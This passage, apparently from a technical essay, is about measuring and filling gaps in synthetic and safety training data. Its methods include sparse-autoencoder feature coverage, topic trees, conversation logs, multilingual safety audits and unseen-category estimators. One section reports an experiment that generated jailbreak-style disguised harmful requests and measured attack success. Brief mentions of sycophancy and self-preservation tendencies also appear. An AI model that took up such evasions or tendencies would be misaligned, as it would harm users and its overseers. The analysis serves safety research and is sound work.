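Prismatic Synthesis, the method the paper is named after, uses gradients to decide which generated items to keep. It clusters the existing pool of data by gradient, asks a model for new items in the style of examples from the pool, and keeps only those that fall into small clusters. It then repeats these steps with the enlarged pool.

With ordinary prompting, performance stopped improving at around 50,000 to 100,000 math problems. Personas helped below 5,000 problems but led to the same plateau. With Prismatic Synthesis, performance kept improving beyond 100,000. A model trained on a million of its problems, with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, averaged 75.3 percent on seven math benchmarks. A comparable model trained on data from a generator about 20 times as large averaged 72.8 percent.

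This method works on sparse regions of the data but not on empty ones. A new item always joins the nearest existing cluster, so the first refusal in a pool of math problems would be kept only if that cluster were small. The generator also sees only examples from the pool, so it is unlikely to write a refusal. G-Vendi has no outside reference, so it can't reveal that refusals are missing.

### Sparse autoencoders

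Activations offer a way to name what is missing. As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one recognizable idea. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Its encoder turns the vector x into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses z to build x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training minimizes

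‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many or strong features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a variant that keeps only the 20 strongest of 65,536 features for each token. They trained it on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 711,000 queries from existing chat and instruction datasets. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on cheese preferences.)

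The features come without names, so the team labeled each one by collecting the ten text spans that activated it most strongly and having GPT-4o mini summarize them and rate their relevance to a task. For the task of detecting toxic requests, the spans for one feature were about whom or what to rob, and those for another were about cheating on tests. A third feature responded to the word "According", and GPT-4o mini rated it irrelevant.

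### Feature Activation Coverage

Li and colleagues compare a dataset with an anchor corpus, a large collection that represents the range of the task. A feature counts as present in a collection if at least one item activates it above a threshold. Let F(anchor) and F(data) be the sets of relevant features present in each. Then:

Feature Activation Coverage = |F(data)| / |F(anchor)|

Missing features = F(anchor) \ F(data)

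The vertical bars mean the number of features in a set, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second".

Suppose the anchor activates features for robbery, drug sales, exam cheating and forged documents, and the dataset activates those for robbery, exam cheating and stalking. The missing features are drug sales and forged documents. Taken literally, the coverage formula gives 3/4, because stalking counts in the numerator even though the anchor lacks it. Counting only features that appear in both sets gives the correct 2/4. The coverage figures Li and colleagues report for their new data avoid this problem because they match the share of missing features that the data activates. For toxicity detection, they found 214 missing features, and their reported coverage of 81.78 percent is 175 out of 214.

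To fill a gap, a generator writes several candidates from the description of a missing feature. The pipeline picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, shows both to the generator as contrasting examples, and prompts it to write more. The pipeline keeps only the new items that activate the feature.

The correlation between coverage and performance was 0.95 for toxicity detection, where the trained model classifies user queries as toxic or not. It was 0.85 for predicting which answers people prefer and 0.72 for following instructions. It was 0.88 for steering a model's tendency toward sycophancy and 0.79 for steering its tendency toward self-preservation, but those tasks had only five and seven missing features, respectively, so coverage could take just a few values.

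Most other measures did poorly on toxicity detection. The share of distinct words correlated with performance at −0.58, and the embedding measures were weak and inconsistent. The entropy of two-word phrases again did better than other word measures, with a correlation of 0.57.

The team also tested whether targeting the missing features caused the gain. Detection performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, was 39.0 without added data. It rose to 45.6 with data aimed at sparse clusters of ordinary activations, 50.6 with data for randomly chosen features, and 62.6 with data for missing, relevant features. The simple Alpaca recipe matched the score for randomly chosen features, so using an autoencoder wasn't enough. Prismatic Synthesis reached 52.1, which suggests that its success in math doesn't automatically carry over to detection.

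Still, the random features could be irrelevant to toxicity as well as already covered by the data, so they differed from the targeted ones in two ways. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from writing more items about toxic requests, whether or not those items fill a gap. Comparing the targeted features with relevant ones that the data already covered would settle this.

### What 2,000 examples replaced

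For instruction following, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 examples, and a model trained on them had a win rate of 21.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They describe this as comparable to the result from 300,000 examples of Magpie, a synthetic dataset. When they generated only 2,000 examples with Magpie's method, the win rate was 6.7 percent.

The figure for 300,000 examples comes from Magpie's own paper, so the training may have differed in other ways. The count of 2,000 examples also excludes the data used to choose them. The autoencoder had trained on 711,000 queries, and the list of about 2,000 missing features came from an anchor corpus. The method requires generating and training on fewer examples, but the builder still needs a large and varied collection to learn what is missing.

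The gains were much smaller on harder reasoning tasks. Across three models, the feature-targeted data raised scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points on GSM8K's math problems and by 0 to 1.5 points on a coding benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that features from a single layer may not capture reasoning that depends on several layers.

### The anchor, the features and their labels

A feature can enter the missing list only if the anchor activates it. Li and colleagues built their anchors from HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, two collections of conversations with human ratings, so a situation absent from both can't appear on the list. The list can also miss a situation that was absent from the autoencoder's training data, because the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

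The features depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens and checked how many features matched those from the largest run. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent matched strictly at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. The autoencoders often learned to reconstruct activations well with much less data than they needed to find the same features as the largest run. Two autoencoders could therefore reconstruct activations about equally well and still give an auditor different lists of gaps.

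The number of features may not matter much for generating data. When Li and colleagues varied it from 16,384 to 131,072, toxicity performance stayed between 59.7 and 62.7. A list of missing features can be a good source of ideas for new examples even if it isn't a reliable inventory of what a dataset lacks.

The choice of model used to find the gaps also matters. A Qwen model improved 1.6 to 5.1 points more with data based on missing features found with Llama than with data based on those found with Qwen itself. Qwen's own activations evidently gave a less useful list of gaps.

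Labels are another source of error. Two annotators checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had rated relevant to toxicity and agreed that 84 percent were relevant. Randomly changing 20 percent of the relevance labels lowered performance modestly, from 62.6 to 59.7. But the annotators saw only features that the model had rated relevant, so their check couldn't find features that the model had wrongly rejected, which were missing from the reference. An auditor should also sample the rejected features, especially for unusual kinds of harm.

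An active feature shows only that a subject is present. A question about robbery can activate the robbery feature whether the answer refuses or gives a plan. One item is enough to count a feature as covered, and coverage depends strongly on the threshold. For one method of generating toxicity data, coverage was 82 percent at a threshold of 0 and 46 percent at a threshold of 1. A builder can compare coverage scores only if they use the same threshold, anchor and autoencoder.

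### An experiment with safety data

The closest test of this approach on alignment data is in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models. The team wanted to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They used an autoencoder with about 65,000 features and had a language model judge which features were relevant to safety.

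For each target feature, a generator wrote a direct request and then disguised versions of it, of the kind people use to get around a model's safeguards. Harmful requests received a refusal, and harmless ones received a helpful answer. The pipeline kept a prompt only if it activated the target feature.

The resulting data covered 99.74 percent of the target features, far more than the same amount of ordinary synthetic safety data. Much of this coverage is expected because the pipeline selects items that activate those features. The Qwen Team acknowledges that feature coverage doesn't by itself guarantee better behavior, so it also trained models on the data.

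Each model in the table was trained on 50,000 general examples from Alpaca plus the safety data shown. The real safety data and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Safety data added | Attack success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
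| 4,000 real and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-targeted | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

The original heading of the third column is "RR". It almost certainly means the refusal rate on harmless prompts, because accuracy in every row equals 100 minus the average of RR and the attack success rate.

A model trained on 8,000 feature-targeted safety examples reached 77.75 percent accuracy, compared with 72.00 percent for one trained on the same number of random synthetic examples. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 36.0 to 20.5 percent. The success rate of attacks rose slightly, from 20.0 to 24.0 percent. The stated aim was to extend refusals to rare harmful situations, but the model became no better at refusing harmful requests.

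The increase in successful attacks may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test with 200 prompts of each type. The increase would then be eight prompts, a difference that could easily arise between two equally safe models. The drop in wrongful refusals would be 31 prompts, which is much harder to explain by chance.

One plausible cause is the harmless half of the new data. Harmless prompts that activate safety features probably share subjects and wording with harmful ones, so training on them would teach a model when refusal is unnecessary. In the earlier experiment on refusal triggers, 248 matched harmless prompts had a similar effect. The Qwen Team didn't train a model without the harmless synthetic items, so the table can't confirm this explanation.

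Fewer wrongful refusals are a benefit, and training on the 8,000 examples gave close to the accuracy of training on 120,000 real ones. But a builder who looked only at accuracy would miss that attack success had not improved. For a medical or security product, those four points could matter more than the other fifteen.

### The value of items in combination

Many selection methods score each item separately and keep the best ones. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, show that this can miss group-level effects. They measure a group's value by training a model with and without it and comparing the model's error on a small reference set. They compare this value with the average of the members' individual values.

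A dataset's effect on a model can differ from the combined effects of its examples measured separately, because examples interact. A model can learn a distinction from both halves of a contrast pair that it would not learn from either half alone. Scoring the items separately would miss this benefit, and it would overvalue two copies of a good example, since the second adds little to the first.

Jiao and Xiong assembled groups of synthetic data with nearly identical average individual scores but different mixtures of subjects, and the groups' measured values varied widely. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on data selected by group value, by individual values or at random. Selecting by group value gave the highest average over six benchmarks at both group sizes, though the gains were small. With groups of 128 items, the averages were 35.2 percent for group value,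 33.5 percent for individual values and 34.2 percent for random selection. With groups of 512, they were 35.2, 34.2 and 34.0 percent.

In pretraining, group selection had a larger advantage on tasks where the model writes its own answer. With groups of 5,120 items, it improved the combined score on three such tasks by 16.9 percent over the starting model, compared with 4.7 percent for random selection. Most of that came from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, and the advantage on SQuAD disappeared with groups of 10,240.

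Measuring group values directly takes a training run for every group. Jiao and Xiong therefore looked for a cheap sign of where individual scores are likely to mislead. They prove that the gap between a group's value and its average individual value is at most

β η² σ² / 2

Here σ² is the average squared distance between the members' gradients and the group's mean gradient, η is the size of the training step, and β is an upper limit on how sharply the error on the reference set curves. When the gradients point in many directions, individual scores can be very inaccurate.

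In the experiments, this gradient spread had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the actual gap. The Vendi score reached at most 0.48, and counts of distinct phrases were unreliable. If a builder could measure only 20 percent of the groups, choosing those with the widest gradient spread recovered 75 percent of the most valuable tenth, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. Computing gradients for only a tenth of each group's items still recovered 69 percent.

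A wide spread is a reason to measure the group as a whole, not evidence that the group is valuable. The result will depend on the reference set, which in the reinforcement learning experiment was 128 graduate-level reasoning questions. Examples that teach a model to hand a decision back to a person might have no value on such questions, so a builder who selected data this way could discard them all.

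## Finding what is missing with an outside reference

An auditor who is looking for gaps in conduct needs a reference that contains the conduct in question. The audit then has four steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as a list of harms, a set of goals or a sample of real conversations.
2. Label every item in the dataset against it.
3. List the cells that are empty or thin. A cell is one entry in the reference or a combination of entries, such as self-harm in Swahili.
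4. Ask what the reference itself omits.

The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Twenty subjects, five languages and three correct responses (help, refuse or defer) make 300 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 items has about 33 per cell on average. Adding ten types of user makes 3,000 cells with about three items each, and many will be empty by chance. It is better to cross only the factors that change what the model should do.

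A language model usually does the labeling, and its mistakes can hide a gap. If it wrongly assigns one item in 1,000 to an empty cell, that cell will appear to hold ten items in a dataset of 10,000. So a person should read everything in the cells that appear to hold few items. The labels should also describe the response, because the subject of a request doesn't show what the item teaches.

### A topic tree

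One possible reference is a tree that divides a subject into increasingly specific topics. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin et al., 2026) describes Simula, a system that uses a language model to build such trees. Given a description such as "a dataset of stories about cats", the model proposes factors like type of cat and intended audience, and expands each into a tree. At every node, it generates subtopics several times, then revises the combined list by adding, removing or merging entries.

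A model reads each item in an existing dataset alongside the whole tree and links it to the most relevant node. Level Ratio Coverage is the share of nodes at each level that the dataset reaches. Suppose a tree of requests to an assistant has four main branches, 20 topics below them and 100 subtopics below those. A dataset that reaches all four branches, 14 topics and 31 subtopics has coverage of 100, 70 and 31 percent, so an auditor who checked only the main branches would miss the gaps below them.

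Davidson and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 items from Simula's datasets and from real ones in fields such as cybersecurity, law and school math. The real data was sometimes more diverse than Simula's and sometimes less when measured by embedding distance, but it almost always covered less of the trees. They reason that if the trees describe their fields completely, the real datasets miss large parts of those fields.

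The comparison favors Simula because it generated its data by sampling nodes from these same trees, while the people who wrote the real exam questions never saw the trees. A fairer test would score both kinds of data on a tree that experts drew independently. Still, an empty node gives an auditor something specific to inspect, which an embedding score doesn't.

A more basic objection is that a model drew the tree. If the model leaves out a branch, the data generated from the tree can lack that branch too and still reach 100 percent coverage. Davidson and colleagues checked for such omissions by comparing Simula's trees with six published expert taxonomies. The table gives the share of the experts' categories that also appear in the model's tree.

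| Expert taxonomy | Simula | One plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | 0.749 | 0.588 |
| Risks of language models | 0.867 | 0.467 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.726 | 0.458 |
| Chemical elements | 0.993 | 0.775 |
| Minerals | 0.762 | 0.442 |
| Classes of animals | 0.458 | 0.349 |

Repeated proposals and review clearly help, but the tree for harmful content still lacked a quarter of the experts' categories. It also contained many sound categories that the experts' list did not. Davidson and colleagues count these along with the matches, which gives a "coverage" of 1.614, where 1 means as many categories as the experts listed. An auditor should not rely on this sum, because it can exceed 1 while a quarter of the known harms are missing.

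Even the completeness figures may be too high. Models from the same family generated the trees and judged the matches, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The expert taxonomies are also public, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. It won't have that advantage with a company's internal rules about what an agent may do.

Researchers can also build a taxonomy from observation. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) derives 57 types of request from an analysis of 1,193 public conversations with AI systems, supplemented by existing research. The taxonomy leaves out subject matter so that a builder can combine it with a list of topics or harms. It is less exposed to a model's blind spots, but the sample is small enough that a type of request that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 30 percent chance of being absent.

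### Stated goals

A builder who knows what the model is for can use those purposes as the reference. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, present a tool for this called GoalCover. The builder states a goal, such as answering medical questions for clinicians. A language model asks clarifying questions, for example about which specialties to include, and splits the goal into separate subgoals. It then scores every training item against every subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for an item that directly demonstrates the skill, and explains each score. The dataset's score on subgoal s is the average:

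Ā(s) = (1/N) Σ A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s)

N is the number of items, and A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s) is the score of the item with prompt xᵢ and response yᵢ. If the average score is below a threshold τ, GoalCover reports a gap and summarizes the explanations for the low scores into a description of what is missing.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give no value for τ, and choosing one is difficult because the average measures a subgoal's share of the dataset. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are perfect examples of handing a decision to a person, and the rest are irrelevant. The average is 0.01, so almost any threshold would flag the subgoal, though 100 good examples may be enough. If all 10,000 items were loosely related and scored 0.4, the average would be 0.4 without a single good example. Counting the items that score at least 0.8 would avoid both errors.

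This happened in the tool's own validation. The team used keywords to remove content on chosen subjects from three datasets, then checked whether the scores for those subjects fell. In a set of 5,000 summaries of US bills, removing those that mentioned money left 25.4 percent of the items. The average score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, although the team had added no healthcare bills. The total healthcare score, which is the average multiplied by the number of items, fell by about 69 percent.

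In all six removals, the targeted subgoal's score had the largest relative drop. Removing healthcare bills cut the healthcare score by 91 percent and barely changed the others. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report an average drop of 25.6 percent for targeted subgoals and 2.1 percent for the rest. The six published drops for targeted subgoals average 31.9 percent, so the 25.6 percent must come from some other calculation, but by either figure the targeted subgoals dropped much more than the rest.

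This is good evidence that the scores respond when known material disappears. It doesn't test whether the clarifying questions lead to the right subgoals, because the researchers chose the subgoals. They argue that a poor set of subgoals would not have separated so cleanly. That argument applies to subgoals that overlap, but a set can separate cleanly and still omit something important. For example, if nobody mentions users who are minors, no item gets a score for how it treats them.

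A training experiment supports using the scores to select relevant data. The team trained Qwen3-14B to summarize financial reports, and another model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. Training on 9,216 unfiltered reports gave a score of 3.77, and training on the 4,375 that best matched the goals gave 4.12. Filtering can't fill a gap, though, and adding 2,209 synthetic examples aimed at the gaps raised the overall score only to 4.20. With the synthetic examples, scores rose for one of the ten report types, stayed the same for three and fell for six.

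GoalCover needs one model call for each pair of item and subgoal. With 10,000 items and 30 subgoals, that is 300,000 calls, so a builder may prefer to score a random sample first.

### The pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is much broader than any list of goals. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, used samples of such corpora as the reference for three open models' instruction data. They turned each document and each instruction-response pair into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and estimated how densely each collection filled each part of the resulting map. In one version of the method, a document marks a gap if

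corpus density at that point / instruction-data density at that point > 1

If a region held 2 percent of the corpus and 0.5 percent of the instruction data, its ratio would be about 4. When the team compared the Tulu v2 instruction dataset with the Dolma corpus in this way, the underrepresented regions included code and scientific literature.

Liang and colleagues then had a larger model turn documents from the gaps into questions and answers. Adding these to the instruction data raised the average benchmark score by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia, although MAP-Neo lost 6.1 points on a coding benchmark. OLMo still gained 2.1 points when the team kept its dataset at the original size, so more data wasn't the only reason it improved.

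Performance was best when the new items amounted to less than 10 percent of the original dataset, and it declined as their share grew. Liang and colleagues suspect that the rewritten items were of lower quality. The items also covered a narrower region of the map than their source documents. A builder should therefore measure a gap again after trying to fill it, because the generator may have reached only part of it.

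A two-dimensional map loses most of the information in an embedding, so two unrelated subjects can land in the same place, and a populated region can hide a gap. Web pages and chat exchanges also read differently, so differences in format may look like differences in content. For a similar reason, the math experiment with seven to 747 seeds did not use human-written problems as its reference.

The larger problem for alignment data is that a corpus consists mostly of documents rather than requests and responses. Comparing a dataset with a corpus can reveal that the dataset contains little about accounting, but not that it lacks examples in which an agent finds fraud in a client's accounts and has to decide whom to tell.

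### Real conversations

Logs of real use contain requests as people actually phrase them. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a search system already in use. Tests with generated queries implied that more than 90 percent of searches needed extra help from a language model, but with real users' queries the figure was 27.8 percent. Real queries averaged seven words and often matched the right article directly, while generated ones were 10 to 20 words long and used a richer vocabulary.

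The most practical public reference is probably WildChat, whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their transcripts. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes the extended release as containing 4.8 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. An auditor could label the dataset and a random sample of these conversations with the same categories, then list the categories that are common in WildChat but rare in the dataset.

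The raw counts need cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the later data, caused by many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. One person's script can make translation look like a widespread need, so it is safer to remove templated prompts or limit the number of conversations per user.

The choice of log also changes the gaps an auditor finds. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied one taxonomy to samples from three collections. Requests for advice or recommendations appeared in 29.0 percent of conversations in WildChat, 28.9 percent in LMSYS and 57.4 percent in ShareGPT. Role-play appeared in 3.0, 9.3 and 7.6 percent, respectively. A dataset with advice in 30 percent of its items would match WildChat but would appear to have a large gap when compared with ShareGPT.

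Several newer sources can serve as a check:

- *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 conversations that run up to January 2026. They come from only 300 paid participants, so a few people's habits may have a large influence.
- *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's consumer chatbot and classified how critical each task was and how people engaged with the answers, as well as the subject.
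- OpenAI publishes the share of ChatGPT messages on each topic, with figures for September 2026. These can show whether an older log's proportions are out of date.

Company studies often describe AI use in terms of paid work. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all mapped conversations onto O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. A teenager's question about whether to tell a parent about self-harm doesn't fit naturally into a list of job tasks. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an independent alternative, the AI Observatory, which pools seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share.

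Published logs also tend to exclude the conversations that matter most for safety. Anthropic removed fewer than 5 percent of the consumer sample for breaking its usage policies, but that could still be about 13,000 conversations. The standard public release of WildChat omits conversations flagged as toxic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) narrowed an earlier version of WildChat further by dropping immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. That made sense for a study of ordinary use, but an auditor who used the remaining sample as a reference would miss a shortage of refusals in any dataset.

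Even when logs are complete, a sample of them can miss rare situations. A situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. Frequency also doesn't measure severity, and one agent deleting a hospital's records may matter more than thousands of badly written poems.

Logs of real use are a good guide to common requests and their wording, but they can't contain situations that haven't arisen yet. Chat transcripts from 2023, for example, could not have included the failures that appeared in OpenAI's internal trial of a long-running model. To cover rare harms and new abilities, people need to draw up a list deliberately.

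### An audit of safety data in three languages

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, ran this kind of audit on published safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, languages chosen to represent low, middle and high levels of available data. Their collection included 20 datasets, some covering more than one of the languages. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate slice, for a total of 25, because a multilingual dataset can be strong in one language and nearly empty in another.

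Their reference was a list of six types of harm. For each type and language, they recorded whether any data existed and whether people had originally written it in that language. "Adapted" in the table means native speakers adjusted a translation to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
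| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Hausa has no self-harm data at all, and neither Hausa nor Swahili has native data on self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss these subjects indirectly, so translations from English may miss the phrases that signal danger. Swahili does have native misinformation data, collected around an election, while French has none, so the gaps aren't only in languages with fewer resources.

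The audit also found that some of the cells that looked filled held less than they seemed to:

- One dataset described 986 Hausa items, but only 300 were available.
- Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets with different labels. One of them listed 101,014 items, most of which would add no new text to an auditor's count.
- A project that machine-translated safety policies and conversations set a minimum quality score of 70. Its Swahili policies scored 93.30, but its Hausa policies scored 66.37 and went into the release anyway.

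The translation result is informative because both languages went through the same process. The quality score might be less reliable for Hausa, but Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was probably specific to the long, formal policy documents.

The table still overstates how much data is useful for building alignment datasets. Most of the Hausa and Swahili slices are labeled social media posts or prompts without responses. These can help to train a classifier or test a model, but they contain no examples of how an assistant should answer someone who is being harassed.

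Two slices did not fit in the table of six harms. One contained Swahili tests, contributed by Kenya's AI safety institute, of whether an agent would commit fraud or leak private information. Onuoha and colleagues point out that a reader could take these tests as evidence that someone had checked Swahili safety in general, although the tests cover none of the six harms. The other contained Hausa requests about physical violence against particular people, which the paper's definition of extremism excludes. Refusal rates for these requests were roughly 40 percent in Hausa and 90 percent in English, though the rates are imprecise because there were only 14 prompts per language. The table would not show this apparent failure.

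Onuoha and colleagues found datasets through citations and targeted searches, and they think they probably missed some. "None" therefore means none among the datasets they examined. They also had no access to companies' private training data, which may fill some of the cells. One person assessed each slice, and they reviewed doubtful cases together.

### Estimating what no list contains

Items that don't fit any category suggest that the reference is incomplete, so labelers should be free to create new categories. The number of categories they see only once or twice can then indicate how many they haven't seen at all. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species a survey missed, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes using it to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down. The book also notes that without such an estimate, it is easy to assume that unseen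 types don't exist.

Suppose labelers sort 10,000 generated items into 400 categories. Twenty categories contain one item each, and ten contain two. Call these counts f₁ and f₂, and the number of items n. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the chance that the next item belongs to a new category, is

f₁ / n = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2 percent

Of the 10,000 items, 20 are alone in their category. Any of these would have opened a new category if it had come last, so the chance that the last item opens one is about 20 in 10,000. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the formula to Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War.

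With an unseen mass of 0.2 percent, the share of categories missing may be higher than 0.2 percent, because the missing ones are probably rare. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate the total number of categories, dividing the number observed by 1 − f₁/n. Here that gives 400 / 0.998, or about 401. This calculation suits categories that are about equally common, but categories in alignment data rarely are.

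Chao1, another estimator from ecology, handles unequal categories better:

total ≥ observed + f₁² / (2f₂) = 400 + 400/20 = 420

If a category is expected to appear λ times in the sample, its chances of appearing zero, one or two times are P₀ = e^−λ, P₁ = λe^−λ and P₂ = λ²e^−λ/2, so P₁²/(2P₂) equals P₀. The Chao1 formula therefore recovers the expected number of unseen categories when all categories are equally common. When some are rarer than others, the true number is higher. This is why *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, describes its estimates as lower bounds.

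A related formula predicts how many new categories further generation would find. If t is the amount of extra data as a fraction of the existing sample, the prediction is t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …, where f₃ is the number of categories seen three times. For 5,000 more items, t is 0.5, and the first two terms give 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The later terms change this only slightly, so a builder can expect about eight new categories and decide whether they justify generating the extra data. The formula becomes unstable when t is above 1. *UCS* (2026) uses the formula to choose examples for prompts and smooths the counts to keep the estimates stable.

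These estimates apply only to the process that produced the sample. A generator given only cooking seeds could produce the same counts, and the 0.2 percent would then be the chance of a new type of cooking question. The 420 categories are those this generator would eventually reach with these seeds and this prompt. To estimate what people might ask an assistant, the auditor has to apply the formulas to a sample of real conversations.

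A word-overlap filter can also distort these estimates. It removes repeats from common categories, which lowers n and makes f₁/n too high, so the labelers should work from a random sample of the unfiltered output. Labeling mistakes can also create false categories with one item each. If 10 of the 20 single-item categories were mistakes, the estimated unseen mass would fall to 0.1 percent and the Chao1 estimate of the total would be 395 categories. Checking the 20 items by hand takes little time and can prevent decisions based on a wrong estimate.

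A second seed set can show what the first one left out. Suppose two teams write seeds without consulting each other, and the datasets generated from them contain 300 and 280 categories, with 120 in common. The second dataset contains 120 of the first one's 300 categories, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all categories, there are 280 / 0.4 = 700 in total. The two datasets together contain only 460, so 240 are missing from both.

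This method is called capture-recapture. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used it to estimate unreported deaths from official and church records as bc/a, where a is the number of deaths in both sources and b and c are the numbers found only in each one. Here that gives 180 × 160 / 120 = 240 again.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a category's presence in one dataset doesn't change the chance that it is in the other. Two seed sets are rarely independent. Their writers may have read the same papers and used the same products, so they both include requests for medical advice but miss cases like an agent that inherits a dead colleague's inbox. If both teams use the same generator, the categories it tends to produce add to the overlap. Under the formula, more overlap implies that the teams have already found most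 of what exists, so the estimate comes out too low.

The teams don't have to influence each other for this to happen. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of inclusion are enough to link two lists. Suppose there are really 1,350 categories, 150 obvious and 1,200 obscure. Within each group, the two datasets reach categories independently:

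| | Number of categories | In dataset A | In dataset B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 150 | 120 | 120 | 96 |
| Obscure | 1,200 | 180 | 160 | 24 |
| Total | 1,350 | 300 | 280 | 120 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 700, barely half the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious categories, which make the datasets look more complete than they are.

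Dependence between the sources can also make the estimate too high. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that this happens when appearing in one source makes appearing in the other less likely. The second team might, for example, read the first team's seeds and avoid repeating them. If that halved the overlap to 60, the estimate would double to 1,400, although the actual number of categories would be the same.

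A third source makes it possible to check for dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. The researchers in Bohol found that two of their official sources were highly interdependent and merged them into one. A builder should likewise merge seed sets written by close colleagues, then look for a third set written by people who do different work and speak different languages, and expand it with a different generator. Even then, a situation that none of the writers or models would produce will not appear in the overlaps, so 700 is better read as a minimum than as the size of the whole range.

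## Testing the trained model where the data is thin

An outside reference can show that a dataset lacks a situation, but not how the trained model will behave in it. The model may still handle it well, because training can carry over to new situations, as it did in the email-agent experiments. Plenty of data doesn't guarantee good behavior either. The Qwen Team's synthetic safety data covered nearly all of its target features without making the model better at refusing harmful requests. A builder therefore has to test the model both in situations the dataset covers and in those it lacks.

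### Behavioral coverage

Behavioral coverage is the share of intended situations in which someone has tested the trained model and found that it acts as intended:

behavioral coverage = situations tested and passed / situations intended

Suppose a list has 40 situations. The builder tests 30 of them, and the model acts as intended in 24. Behavioral coverage is 24/40, or 60 percent. Dividing by the 30 tested situations would give 80 percent, and a builder could then raise the score by leaving hard situations untested.

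The test needs a definite passing criterion, such as a failure rate below a limit that the builder sets beforehand. The limit can be loose if a failure means a clumsy recommendation letter, and strict if the model is an agent with access to hospital records.

An average failure rate over all situations can hide consistent failure in one of them. A model that never fails in 39 situations and always fails in the fortieth has an average failure rate of 2.5 percent. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) credits CheckList, an earlier method for testing language software, with showing that overall accuracy can miss important failures and that structured tests help people find more of them.

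*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, tries to fix the average by multiplying five coverage scores together and taking the fifth root, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. But if one score is 0.1 and the other four are 1, the result is still 0.63. A list of the failed cells is more useful than either this average or an ordinary one.

### Writing and running the probes

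A probe is a test prompt, or a whole simulated task, together with a statement of what the model should do. Testing by cell takes four steps:

1. For each situation on the list, write down the correct conduct before looking at any of the model's responses.
2. Collect probes from sources that had no part in making the training data.
3. Run them with the system prompt, tools and settings that the finished product will use.
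4. Record passes, failures and errors separately for each cell.

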